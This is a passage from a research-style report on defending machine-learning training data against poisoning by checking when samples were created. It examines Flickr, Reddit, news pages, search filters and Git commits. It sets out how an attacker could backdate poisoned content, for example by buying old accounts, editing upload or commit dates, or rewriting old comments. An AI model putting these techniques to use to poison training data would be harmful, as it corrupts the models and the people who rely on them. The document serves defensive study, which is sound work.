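Their defence, Antidote, replaces the usual measure of variation with one based on medians, which a few extreme values can't shift far. It doesn't use dates. In their tests, poisoning had little effect on it, and it performed about as well as the original when there was no attack.

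### Grouping records by device or account

A company's records usually show who sent each item as well as when it arrived. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed using this information to find poisoned data in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They grouped training data by provenance, meaning the recorded origin of each item, such as the device or account that sent it. Data could also be grouped by time. An attacker who takes over one sensor will probably poison much of what it sends, so the company should judge all of that sensor's data together.

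To test a group, the company trains one model with the group's data and one without it, then measures both on a set of examples it trusts. If the model trained without the group does better, the company discards the whole group. An older method tested samples one by one, which takes far more training runs and can miss poisoned samples that each do little harm.

A company with no trusted examples can split each group's data between training and testing, but it must leave the suspect group out of both when it judges that group. In a small simulation, Baracaldo and colleagues found that removing the poison only from the training half lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test half still contained the attacker's wrong answers. When they removed it from both halves, accuracy rose to 93% and the method correctly identified the bad source.

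Their main experiments used trusted examples and imaginary networks of devices. In one set they used artificial data with two classes, so a random guess would be right half the time. These are the average accuracies when each device supplied 50 data points:

| Devices the attacker controls | No defence | Bad groups removed | Only clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
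| 40% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| 60% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 92.4% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The method helped a great deal when the attacker controlled a fair number of devices, but did slightly worse than no defence when the attacker controlled only 10%. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest choosing the group size carefully, since wrongly discarding a large group of good data does a lot of harm. In a test with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the method needed at least 120 trusted examples to beat no defence, and came close to perfect detection with 280. When each device supplied 100 data points, the method stopped helping once the attacker controlled half the devices.

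The experiments made the task easier than it would be in practice, because each dishonest device sent only poisoned data and the rest sent none. A careful attacker would send good data from each account too, to hide the poison. Baracaldo and colleagues also assumed that the sources acted independently, and left colluding sources to future work. The spammers who attacked Gmail had thousands of accounts working together, and removing any one of them would barely change the filter.

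A company could try larger groups, such as all the accounts opened in the same week. Its server recorded the sign-up dates, so a spammer who opened 5,000 accounts last Tuesday could not spread them over earlier years. But the spammer could buy old accounts, whose sign-up dates would be accurate but of no use to the company. The date of each report would still be right, so a defence that counts time should use the time of the report and ignore the age of the account.

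The method is also hard to scale because it trains a new model for every group it tests. That may be reasonable for a few dozen sensors and a small classifier, but not for a large language model with millions of users.

### What companies tell outsiders

People outside the company can't see these records and have to rely on what the company publishes. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the summary must give the period in which the developer collected the data, with a notice if collection is ongoing. It must also give the dates when the developer first used the datasets.

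OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents by the deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, while xAI sued to have the law struck down. The firm also notes that the law sets no specific penalty. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), another law firm, Goodwin, found that OpenAI's short summary touched on all 12 required categories and that Anthropic's document was more structured. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users among its sources, alongside public data, data from partners, work by human trainers and synthetic data. The business news site PYMNTS noted that the law doesn't define how much detail a high-level summary needs.

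The European Union also requires a public summary, on a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The template has fields for the latest date on which the developer acquired training data and, for pages that the developer's own crawlers gathered, the period of collection. For some time the largest developers published no such summaries, which Tech Policy Press criticized in *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. OpenAI has since published them for several models, including GPT-5.5 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. The description of data types and quantities in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also applies to all later releases in that model's lifecycle, so a reader can't use it to tell one release's data from another's.

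A date range for a whole dataset gives very little information about the date of any one sample. Suppose two developers each train on a million chats and accurately state that they collected them from January 2023 to June 2026, a span of 42 months. The first has about the same number of chats from every month, while the second has one from each of the first 41 months and 999,959 from June 2026. An attacker who was active only in June 2026 could have written at most about 2.4% of the first dataset, but nearly all of the second.

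A range of collection dates can still rule some things out. If a developer finished collecting in December 2025, an attacker who started in March 2026 cannot have put anything into that dataset, provided the developer didn't later add labels or download fresh copies of linked files. The start of the range is less useful, because a developer who began collecting in 2023 may have collected text from 2010. If collection is still going on, the range has no end date. The date of first use helps only if the developer added nothing to the dataset afterwards.

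Monthly counts would at least show the difference between the two developers. To prove that a particular chat was in the dataset by a given month, a company would have to publish a fingerprint of its records at the time, ideally with a signed timestamp from someone else.

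## Upload and posting dates on Flickr and Reddit

Some sites publicly show a date for everything their users post. *TiC-CLIP* used such dates to build two collections, TiC-YFCC, with about 15 million captioned images from Flickr, and TiC-RedCaps, with about 12 million images from the discussion site Reddit. A third and much larger collection, TiC-DataComp, uses crawl dates. Reddit's dates are much more reliable than Flickr's, although the two look alike in the data. A Reddit user can't change the time of a post, whereas a Flickr member can edit a photo's upload date on the website.

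### Splitting the collections by year

The Flickr images come from *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015), which released metadata for 100 million photos and videos that members uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under licences that allow reuse. Each record has both a taken date and an upload date. Some taken dates are odd, because some members dated scans of old books to the early 19th century, when the books first appeared, and some cameras with wrong clocks dated photos in the future. *TiC-CLIP* used the upload dates and took only the 15 million images that OpenAI had earlier selected because their captions contained natural text.

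Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) built *RedCaps* from image posts in 350 subreddits, which are Reddit's topic communities. They chose communities about subjects such as birds, food or crafts, where people tend to describe the picture in the post's title, and used that title as the caption. The posts date from 2008 to 2020, and each record includes the time the user submitted the post.

The early years had few samples, so *TiC-CLIP* merged them and ended up with four groups per collection:

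| TiC-YFCC group | Images | TiC-RedCaps group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 4,337,727 | 2017 and earlier | 4,220,262 |
| 2009–2010 | 4,050,166 | 2018 | 1,660,003 |
| 2011–2012 | 3,976,339 | 2019 | 2,526,575 |
| 2012–2014 | 2,312,753 | 2020 | 3,115,715 |

A merged group takes the latest year in its range, so a Reddit post from 2011 counts as 2017, which errs on the safe side. But four groups are too few for a vote among periods. With one classifier per group, the guarantee could extend back two groups at most, even if all four classifiers agreed and ties went to the right category. A defender would do better to use the original timestamps, which are precise to the second, and form monthly groups. That would also settle which group the 2012 Flickr images belong to, since two of the ranges include that year.

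*TiC-CLIP* built the collections to study how to keep models up to date, not how to defend them, but one of its results is relevant to defence because it suggests how much accuracy is lost by relying on old data. In one experiment on TiC-YFCC, models trained on all the data up to a given period matched images and captions correctly 60.2% of the time for that period, but only 27.6% of the time for later periods. Some of the gap probably arises because the earliest models, which were tested on the most later periods, had also trained the least.

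### What a Flickr member can edit

Flickr's *standard photos response apis for civilized age* (2008), a post on the company's developer blog, lists three times in a photo's record: when it was taken, when it was uploaded, and when its metadata was last changed. In the post's example, the last change came about 30 hours after the upload.

Flickr now lets members edit the upload date of one photo or a whole batch on its website, but not in its phone apps. They can also edit it through the API, which lets other programs read and change Flickr's records. This isn't new, as a user in SourceForge's *set post date to creation date* (2008) asked the makers of a photo program to copy each photo's taken date into the upload date automatically. *Updating Flickr metadata using Python* (2023) gives a short script that does the same.

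Both users, like many photographers, simply wanted to show their photos in the order they took them. Visitors see a member's photos in order of upload date unless they log in and change the setting. But an upload date copied from the camera includes any error in the camera's clock, and it overwrites the time the server recorded. Members could already replace upload dates with camera dates in 2008, so some of the upload dates in YFCC100M are probably camera dates.

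The SourceForge request also mentions that the upload date can't be earlier than the day the member joined, a limit Laughing Meme described in 2011. Flickr's current help page explains the editing but doesn't mention this limit, so a collector who wants to rely on it should first test whether it still applies, using their own account.

### Old accounts

If the rule still holds, an attacker who starts in March 2026 and opens new accounts can't give anything a date before March 2026. This is enough to satisfy the first half of Wang and Feizi's assumption.

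The protection fails if the attacker gets hold of an old account. Suppose a member opened an account on 5 May 2009 and sells it in 2026. The buyer uploads a new photo on 10 March 2026 and changes its upload date to 20 June 2010. The account existed on that day, so the rule allows it, and the photo now looks more than 15 years older than it is. The buyer could go back as far as 5 May 2009 but no further. In general,

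greatest possible backdating = true upload date − date the account was opened.

A defender has to assume that an attacker might buy, steal or already own one of the oldest accounts. Flickr has had members since 2004, so a defender collecting photos in 2026 would have to allow for about 22 years of backdating. A guarantee could cover some of the photos only if Flickr's history were longer than that, and it isn't.

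An attacker also wouldn't need many old accounts. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015), the 99.2 million photos in YFCC100M came from 578,268 members, an average of about 170 each. But Thomee and colleagues mention one photographer with 200,000 photos in the dataset, so another account that supplied that many would not be unique. A collector could cap the photos taken from each account, which would at least force an attacker to find more old accounts.

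A photo's identifier may reveal that the photo was backdated. The photo in Flickr's 2008 example has an identifier just under 2.8 billion, while the one that alexwlchan uploaded in February 2024 has an identifier above 53 billion. If Flickr issues identifiers in roughly rising order, which two photos can't prove, a photo uploaded in 2026 and dated 2010 would have an identifier far too high for its date. YFCC100M contains 100 million pairs of identifiers and upload dates, more than enough to test the pattern and to estimate how many dates members had edited by 2014.

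A photo's licence history offers another check, because Flickr stores the date of each licence change. The example in *How does Flickr's getLicenseHistory handle photos with no license changes?* has changes from January 2011 and September 2020, and the earlier one is good evidence that the photo's record existed by 2011. Most members probably never change a licence, though, so the check would cover only some photos. It also can't show that the record still holds the same picture.

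### Replaced photos

Members can also replace a picture while keeping its date. The Digital Story's *Handy Replace Photo Command in Flickr* (2013) recommends this to photographers who post a picture straight from the camera and later want to substitute an edited version. The feature therefore existed while members were still uploading photos that ended up in YFCC100M. Flickr still offers it for photos, but not for videos, and according to its help page, the new image can be a different version entirely.

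The identifier check can't detect a replaced picture, because the photo keeps its number and upload date. Replacing the picture changes the last-update time, but any other edit does too, so a recent time doesn't prove a replacement.

An old last-update time is more informative. If a photo's record last changed in 2013, nobody has replaced the file or edited the upload date since then. According to the SourceForge request, members can set the upload and taken dates through the API, but the request mentions no way to set the last-update time. That makes the last-update time a safer birth date than the upload date. The photo from the bought account would count as 2026, whatever upload date the buyer chose. But a harmless photo from 2010 would also count as 2026 if its owner corrected a spelling mistake in the title this year.

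A model that learns from captioned images can be poisoned through a photo's title or description as well as through the image. If a Flickr member rewrites a ten-year-old caption, the upload date stays the same but the last-update time changes. Thomee and colleagues did not include the last-update time in their metadata, so a developer can't use it to check for later edits in the dataset as published.

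TiC-YFCC is still fairly safe from new attacks because its upload dates come from metadata saved in 2014, which later edits on Flickr can't change. Thomee and colleagues were also storing copies of the photos, which protects developers who use those copies if someone later replaces a photo on Flickr. To put a poisoned photo into the 2004–2008 group, an attacker would have had to act by 2014 with an account at least six years old. A developer who collects from Flickr now has no such protection, because anyone with an old account can still upload photos and backdate them.

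*TiC-CLIP* checked 10,000 of its crawl dates against Flickr's upload dates, which it treated as correct. This is a reasonable way to measure typical errors, but it could not have revealed deliberate backdating on Flickr.

### Posts on Reddit

Reddit's server records the creation time when a user submits a post, and the site has no setting for changing it. According to ITGeared, a technology site, a user who wants to change a post's title has to delete the post and publish a new one, which gets a new creation time. Simular's *How to edit Reddit posts* gives the same rule, and wikiHow's *Edit a Reddit Post on iPhone or iPad* adds that users can't edit photo, video or link posts at all. These guides agree, but none of them is Reddit's own documentation.

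The date of a title in TiC-RedCaps therefore meets all the conditions for a reliable upload date. Reddit's server sets it, nobody outside Reddit can edit it, and the title itself can't be changed. Buying an account doesn't let anyone backdate a post, since anything posted from it in 2026 gets a 2026 date. The date is less reliable for the image, because the post contains only a link to it, and the content at that link may change.

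Creation times are less reliable for the text of Reddit discussions than for the titles, because users can edit text posts and comments without changing the creation time. Reddit marks an edited text post with an asterisk. Someone who buys an account opened in 2012 could rewrite a comment from that year, and a developer who looked only at creation times would take the new words for old ones. As on Flickr, account age limits this, because an account has no comments from before it existed. The attacker can also rewrite only comments that the previous owner wrote, whereas on Flickr the buyer of an old account could add any number of new photos to an old year.

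### Creation time and retrieval time

Much research on Reddit relies on Pushshift, an archive that began copying the site in 2015. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes 651.8 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from June 2005 to April 2019. Each record includes a creation time and an edit field supplied by Reddit. The edit field contains either the time of an edit or the word "false". Pushshift adds the time it retrieved the item.

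Comparing these times exposes some changes and misses others, as a few invented cases show:

| What happened | Created | Edited | Retrieved | What a user of the archive can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the comment | 3 May 2018 | No | 3 May 2018 | The words existed on 3 May 2018 |
| The author rewrote it before Pushshift's visit | 3 May 2012 | 9 June 2015 | 20 August 2015 | The words may be three years newer than the creation time |
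| The author rewrote it in 2026, after the visit | 3 May 2018 | No | 3 May 2018 | Nothing about the edit, but the archive has the original words |
| Someone changed the picture behind a link in 2026 | 3 May 2018 | No | 3 May 2018 | Nothing about the change, and the archive has only the link |

The retrieval time is the safest date for the archived words, because the archive's copy can't have changed after that moment unless someone altered the archive. It also doesn't depend on Reddit's edit field. If the retrieval came seconds after the post, the two dates are effectively the same, but for older material they can be years apart. Pushshift can't have retrieved a comment from 2006 before 2015, so the comment would be dated at least nine years too late. A defender could instead use the edit time where Reddit recorded one and the creation time otherwise, but would then be trusting Reddit to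 have recorded every edit.

The retrieval time applies only to the copy that Pushshift made. Suppose a developer takes a list of comments from Pushshift, downloads their current text from Reddit in 2026, and keeps Pushshift's retrieval times. A comment rewritten a week before the download could then appear to have been archived in its current form in 2018. Desai and colleagues also took post identifiers from Pushshift and the rest of each record from Reddit, but this does not affect their titles because Reddit titles can't be changed. They downloaded everything again in August 2021, so that month is the latest possible date for any title they released.

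Archives also have gaps. *Self-induced consensus of Reddit users to characterise the GameStop short squeeze* (2021) used Pushshift data on the forum whose members drove up GameStop's share price in January 2021. Pushshift did not release the data for three of the most important days, 25 to 27 January, until 31 August. The study also found items whose authors had deleted their accounts before Pushshift could copy the items. A late release doesn't show that the posts were copied late, but users of the archive should check each record's retrieval time rather than assume that January's posts were copied in January.

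### Removing old posts

Even with fixed titles and times, an attacker can still remove old samples, which also counts as poisoning in Wang and Feizi's model. Desai and colleagues published links instead of images so that users could withdraw their pictures by deleting their posts. The owner of an old account can therefore delete a 2012 post and remove it from every later download. Desai and colleagues say that users very rarely delete posts more than six months old, but that pattern doesn't apply to someone who bought an account in order to delete its posts.

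Reddit votes can also remove other people's old posts from a dataset. Desai and colleagues kept only posts with at least two more upvotes than downvotes. They waited at least six months after each post for the votes to settle, but they read the scores of 2012 posts in 2021. Until then, anyone who could still vote a 2012 post below the threshold could keep it out of the dataset, even without an old account. A collector who saved each month's posts and scores six months later would leave much less time for this.

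## Publication dates on news pages and in search engines

Every news site sets its own rule for dates, unlike Reddit, which uses one rule for all its dates. A collector has to extract each date from the page, in whatever form the publisher wrote it, unless the dates are already supplied, as they were with the HuffPost headlines.

### How software finds a date

One common tool, htmldate, came out of a dictionary project in Berlin, where researchers wanted to know when people first used a word. Barbaresi (2020), in *htmldate*, explains that neither a page's address nor the server's response is a reliable guide to its date, so a program has to search the page itself. The current htmldate code works through these steps and normally stops at the first acceptable date:

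1. It looks for a complete date in the page's address, such as 2015/06/14.
2. It reads the metadata in the page's header, which browsers don't display, and then any structured data in a format called JSON-LD. Either can contain a publication date and a date of last change.
3. It searches the body of the page for elements that the publisher has marked as dates or bylines, and then checks headings and time tags.
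4. It looks for less obvious clues, such as a timestamp in the text, a date in an image's address or a short line next to the headline.
5. As a fallback, it collects whatever else on the page looks like a date and picks one, partly by how often each occurs. If all it can find is a copyright notice or a bare year, it uses that.

The order in which htmldate checks for dates, and its settings, can make a large difference. Suppose an article has 2015/06/14 in its address, a matching publication date in its header, and a last-change date of 10 March 2026. By default, htmldate would choose the latest date in the metadata, but it checks the address first and returns 14 June 2015. If the user sets it to check the address later, it returns 10 March 2026. The later date is safer for a defender, because some of the text may be that new.

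The fallback can make an article look older or newer than it is. If htmldate finds only a year, it adds 1 January, so an article from November 2026 can look ten months too old. At this last stage, it also rejects any date earlier than the year in the copyright notice. Many sites update that notice every January, which can make an old article look new.

A publisher controls all of these clues, including the address. To check that a date is plausible, the program only requires it to fall between an earliest and a latest acceptable day, so a new article dated 2015 passes.

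### How accurate the tools are

htmldate's *Evaluation* compares several free tools on 1,000 web pages, most of them German. A date counts as correct if it has the right day. The published rates from June 2026 work out to roughly these numbers of pages:

| Tool | Correct date | Wrong date | No date |
|---|---|---|---|
| htmldate, extensive search | 903 | 91 | 6 |
| htmldate, fast search | 861 | 71 | 68 |
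| newspaper4k | 680 | 66 | 254 |
| news-please | 680 | 125 | 195 |
| goose3 | 545 | 41 | 414 |

The fast search skips most of the fallback. The extensive search found a date for 62 more pages, but it also got 20 more pages wrong, so the extra dates are much less reliable than the rest. A user can't easily filter them out, because htmldate doesn't show where it found a date. *From htmldate*, written by the makers of the rival program turbohtml, points this out. In their test on 200 news pages, htmldate gave the right date for 89% and turbohtml for 85%.

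The larger test used only pages with a clearly identifiable date, so accuracy on an ordinary crawl is probably lower. It also measured how well a tool finds the date on the page, not whether that date is true. Even a perfect tool will return a false date if the publisher puts one in the metadata.

### Rebuilding two weeks of missing news

*ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) gives an idea of what these methods produce on a large scale. GDELT, a project that monitors news around the world, lost its article records for 14 June to 2 July 2025. Klimin rebuilt part of them from Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages. The reconstruction contains 281,620 articles, about 14% of the number GDELT would normally have recorded.

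Klimin took the publication dates from the saved pages and recorded how the software had found each one:

| Where the software found the date | Date with a time | Day only |
|---|---|---|
| JSON-LD | 172,942 | 2,162 |
| Header metadata | 55,288 | 1,616 |
| A labelled time tag | 4,452 | 501 |
| The first time tag on the page | 4,783 | 177 |
| The extraction program's fallback | 0 | 39,699 |

In all, 84.3% of the dates were precise to the minute. Of the 44,155 that gave only a day, about nine in ten came from the fallback. Most of these were timestamped midnight, which created a false burst of news at the start of each day. That would distort a study of hourly news but matters little to a defender who sorts articles by month.

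A date that is precise to the minute can still be wrong by years. Klimin warns that nobody has independently checked these times. The archives recorded when they saved each page, however, which allowed one simple check. In 8,062 cases, or 2.9%, the archive had saved the page before its supposed publication. Klimin suggests that the software may have picked the wrong date, the page may have changed, or the archive's records may be wrong.

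### Why the check misses backdating

Like any crawl date, an archive's capture time is the latest that the article can have appeared. If the date on the page is later than the capture, and the archive's clock is right, the date on the page must be too late. Backdating moves the date the other way, further from the capture, so it never produces a contradiction. Four invented articles show the difference:

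| Really published | Date on the page | Archive saved it | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | 20 June 2025 | 19 June 2025 | Yes |
| 18 June 2025 | 20 June 2025 | 21 June 2025 | No |
| 18 June 2025 | 18 June 2015 | 19 June 2025 | No |
| 18 June 2015 | 18 June 2015 | 19 June 2025 | No |

The second date is also wrong, but the archive visited the page too late to reveal the error. The third article is backdated by ten years and the fourth is genuine, but a collector sees the same two dates for both. The backdated article therefore looks like an old one that the archive was slow to visit.

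A long gap between publication and capture is not a reliable sign of backdating, because too many such gaps are innocent. GDELT's ordinary records from the surrounding weeks include a publication time for about 1.46 million articles. GDELT processed 24,848 of them (1.7%) more than 30 days after that time. Presumably, some were old articles that GDELT found late and others had the wrong date. Any backdated articles would be in the same group, and the two times wouldn't distinguish them from the rest.

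For a defence that relies on elapsed time, the time when the collector captured a page is a better source than the page's stated publication date. GDELT typically processed an article about two hours after its stated publication. In Klimin's reconstruction, the median delay for articles that gave a time of publication was 5.7 hours in the Wayback Machine and 1.2 hours in Common Crawl. Using the capture time would have made most of these articles look only a few hours too new. However, Klimin could recover only articles that an archive had saved, and the delay could be much longer for less prominent pages.

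### Search engines let later information through

Search engines can also find old pages. Google has a filter for pages from before a given day, and DuckDuckGo lets users choose a range of dates. Researchers use such filters to test how well language models predict events. They take a question whose answer is already known, show the model only pages from before the question opened, and ask for a forecast. If the pages contain the answer, the test doesn't measure the model's ability to predict.

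El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well the date filters work. They used 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and set each cutoff to the day the question opened. They fetched about 100 pages per question through Google's filter, and did the same through DuckDuckGo's for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored every page from 0 to 4 for how much information from after the cutoff it revealed. A score of 3 meant the page strongly suggested the answer or settled part of it, and a 4 meant it gave the answer.

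| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scored 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page scored 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The problem was worse for older cutoffs. With a cutoff in 2021, 46.3% of the pages Google returned contained information from after that date, compared with 26.6% for cutoffs in 2025. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the difference to older pages having had more time to change.

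### Changed pages and false dates

El Lahib and colleagues give four causes, with an example of each:

| Cause | Cutoff | What the filter returned |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher updated the page | November 2021 | A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, with launches up to 2023 |
| Newer material appeared around the article | November 2021 | An article from 2016 beside a teaser about a missile launch in December 2023 |
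| An expected event was missing | October 2021 | A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025, with no war in it |
| The page's own date was wrong | November 2021 | A page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentions Finland joining NATO in 2023 |

Only the last page, the Iran timeline, has a false date. It was a newer page that the filter should have excluded, and its address even contained the year and month 2025/06. The missile database was first published in 2017 and the other article in 2016, but by the time the researchers fetched them, those dates no longer applied to everything on the page.

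These errors need different remedies. A program that strips out menus and sidebars could have removed the missile teaser. A last-modified date would help with the database if the publisher kept it current, but it would not have helped with the NATO page, where the last-modified date was wrong. A copy saved before the cutoff would avoid all four problems. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using such copies but did not test them.

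Because pages change after publication, an attacker could get new text assigned an old date without falsifying anything. On a site that lists its latest headlines beside every article, one new headline can appear on thousands of old pages. A developer who downloads those pages today and keeps their publication dates will date the headline to 2016 on one page and 2019 on another. The developer's text extraction may or may not remove the sidebar.

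### What the leaks did to the forecasts

To see whether the leaks mattered, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. They measured its error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability of "yes", and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

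The model's error was 0.242 with pages that revealed nothing from after the cutoff, about the same as with no pages. With the pages that had scored 3 or 4, its error fell to 0.108. It had fewer than five of these pages per question on average, compared with more than 70 of the pages that revealed nothing. The effect across all the questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose these 93 for having at least one page that gave away the answer.

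The percentages depend on how accurately the model scored the pages. Two people scored 134 of the pages, and the model gave the same score 76.1% of the time, with 0 and 1 counted as one score. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. But the researchers also checked the model's instructions against these human scores while refining the instructions, so agreement may be lower on other pages.

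Even a few mistakes by the judge could noticeably inflate the share of questions counted as affected, since one page is enough to count a question. If the judge wrongly gave 1% of clean pages a score of 3 or more, and its mistakes were independent, about 63% of questions with 100 clean pages each would appear to have a leak. The judge's actual rate of such mistakes is unknown, so this doesn't show that the 71% is too high, but the figure is less certain than its reported precision.

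The forecasting test isn't fully conclusive, because the same model judged the pages and made the forecasts. El Lahib and colleagues point out that it may misread a page the same way both times. The judge also knew the correct answer, so it could have picked out an ambiguous page that seemed to support that answer, then read it the same way as a forecaster. Using a different model as the judge would have made the test stronger. The four example pages don't depend on the scores, though, and they are enough to show that the filters can't guarantee old text.

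### The return of a dead Apple blog

None of those four examples involved an obvious attempt to deceive. The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW) is a clearer case of a publisher putting new text under an old identity. The site started in 2004 and closed in 2015. According to Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* (2024), Yahoo sold the domain name, but not the old articles, to Web Orange Limited in 2024. The new owners said they had rewritten the articles from copies on archive.org. MacRumors' *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content* (2024) describes thousands of AI rewrites alongside newly generated stories.

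The owners put former writers' names on the articles, with portraits that appeared to be AI-generated. One of those writers, Christina Warren, objected publicly. The site then replaced many of the names, changing hers to "Mary Brown".

Some articles on the site had old dates and others had new ones. Warren told Engadget that the site credited her with articles going back to 2004, three years before she started there. *The Unofficial Apple AI Weblog* (Tsai, 2024) quotes the journalist Adam Engst, who also found thousands of articles going back to 2004. This suggests that many rewrites kept the dates of the originals. But Snell's *TUAW returns as a gross, zombie AI-generated garbage site* describes an article about Mac OS X Jaguar and Tiger, Apple operating systems from the early 2000s, that was dated 1 July 2024. Boing Boing's *The Unofficial Apple Weblog returns as plagiarized hyperslop*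 (2024) describes screenshots from Warren that showed new posts from that July under her name. Most of the reporting was about the stolen names, so it is unclear how many rewrites had old dates.

Those that did were backdated by up to 20 years. The facts in them may have been old, but the words did not exist until the new owners produced them. Someone who wanted to poison training data could have changed the text in the same step.

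Engst suspected that the owners had copied the old addresses from the Wayback Machine and put a rewrite at each one. Many other sites still linked to those addresses, so links that had been dead for years worked again. Engst thought the purpose was to improve the site's search ranking and sell advertising. Because the addresses were reused, a collector who dates pages by when an address first appeared would make the same mistake as one who trusts the publication date. The two dates would agree and might seem to confirm each other. Comparing the text with a copy saved before 2015 would expose the rewrite.

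Other sites besides TUAW have been revived. MacRumors notes that the same buyer had earlier taken over another Apple site, iLounge. Willison (2024) quotes a journalist who found that a revived version of the Washington Independent had put the name of someone who probably never existed on an article the journalist published there more than ten years earlier. In that case the article seems to have been genuine and only the author was false.

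Anyone can start a site today and date its first article 2004, so an attacker doesn't need an old domain. But an old domain makes the date more believable, especially to a collector who checks whether the site existed at the time. The greatest possible backdating, b, has no useful limit for a defence that relies on publication dates alone.

### Why publishers make old articles look new

Most publishers have more reason to make an article look new than old. Practical Ecommerce advises online shops to update their pages regularly, because this helps search rankings and because readers prefer current information on most topics. A publisher can do this honestly by revising the article, but changing only the date is quicker.

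Google (2019) told publishers that they could give an article a fresh date after a substantial change, but should not "artificially freshen" it without adding anything significant. Practical Ecommerce quotes a stricter version that also forbids deleting an article and redirecting readers to a slightly altered copy. Search Engine Land's *Google explains how dates within search results snippets work* reports that some publishers had, intentionally or not, made Google News treat stories as newer than they were.

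Google estimates a page's date from several factors rather than simply accepting the one the page gives. Publishers can influence the estimate with a clear visible date and structured data. Google asks that the two match and that neither be in the future, but a false date can meet both conditions.

For a defender, a refreshed date is usually the safer error. But it removes articles from the older periods, perhaps starting with the most popular, since those are most worth refreshing.

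Refreshed dates can still weaken a guarantee based on an attack's duration. Suppose an attacker spends a few days in March 2024 leaving poisoned comments on several articles. The publisher gives one of those articles a new date every January, and a collector first downloads it in February 2026. The comment on that article is then dated January 2026, although the attacker did nothing to postdate it. The other articles keep their March 2024 dates, so the attack appears to have lasted 22 months.

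## Commit dates in public code

Developers also train language models on public source code. Most programmers record their work with Git, which keeps every version of a project and attaches dates and a cryptographic hash to each change. The dates usually come from the programmer's own computer, and the hash doesn't verify them, so they aren't necessarily more reliable than the dates on news articles, even though they seem to be.

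### What a commit contains

A commit is one recorded change to a project. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, write the hash of a commit as

h = H(p, a, c, t_a, t_c, D),

where D is the change itself, p is the hash of the previous commit (the parent), a is the author, c is the committer, and t_a and t_c are a date for each of them. The hash also serves as the commit's ID.

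The author date is when someone first made the commit, and the committer date is when someone last modified it. Suppose Ana fixes a bug on Monday, and on Thursday a colleague moves her fix on top of newer work, which programmers call rebasing. The commit keeps Monday as its author date and gets Thursday as its committer date. Amending a commit, for example to correct its description, also updates the committer date. The two dates are identical most of the time, according to *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data* (Flint, Chauhan and Dyer, 2022).

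*Does the Tool Matter?* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) compared two research programs that sort commits into periods. The programs put some commits in different periods, partly because one used author dates and the other used committer dates. The committer date is safer for a defender because it is normally the later of the two. But Git lets users specify both dates when they create a commit, so an attacker can set them to any day.

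Contributors push their commits to a hosting site such as GitHub, sometimes weeks after making them. GitHub's server records when the push arrives, but it can't correct the dates inside the commits without changing their IDs. If someone edits a file on GitHub's website, the server creates the commit and dates it using its own clock. An archive may visit the project later. The largest is Software Heritage, a non-profit that crawls public code and records the time of each visit.

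### What the hashes prove

Every commit contains its parent's hash, so the parent must have existed first. Changing a single character or date in an old commit changes its ID and the IDs of all the commits that follow it. Anyone who knows the ID of the latest commit can therefore check the content and order of the whole history before it.

Git doesn't check a commit's dates against a clock when it computes the hash, so an attacker can write 200 commits this afternoon, date them from 2012 to 2015, and get valid hashes for all of them. The hashes would reveal any later change to the dates, but they can't show that the original dates were correct.

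The chain allows one check on dates, because a commit must be created after its parent. If an attacker adds a commit dated 2015 to a project whose previous commit is dated 2026, the contradiction is visible. The attacker can avoid this by starting a new project, or by copying an old one and adding the commit to its 2015 state.

The chain is more useful if someone trustworthy recorded a commit's ID at a known time. If Software Heritage saved a commit in 2017, all the commits before it in the chain must also have existed by 2017. A signed timestamp on that one ID would prove the same thing.

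### Rewritten histories

Software Heritage keeps old copies of each repository, meaning a project's files together with their history, so researchers can detect when someone has rewritten that history. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive visits to the same repository and counted its history as altered if at least one commit from an earlier visit was missing from a later one. Of 111 million repositories with at least two visits, 1.22 million (1.10%) had altered histories.

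The researchers then looked for the commits that someone had changed directly, leaving out those that only got new IDs because an earlier commit had changed. In 1,160,725 of the directly altered commits, the files were the same before and after, and only the information about the commit differed:

| What changed | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Committer date | 864,607 | 74% |
| Author date | 769,287 | 66% |
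| Message | 691,060 | 60% |
| Author | 667,424 | 58% |
| Committer | 649,937 | 56% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many commits changed in several ways at once.

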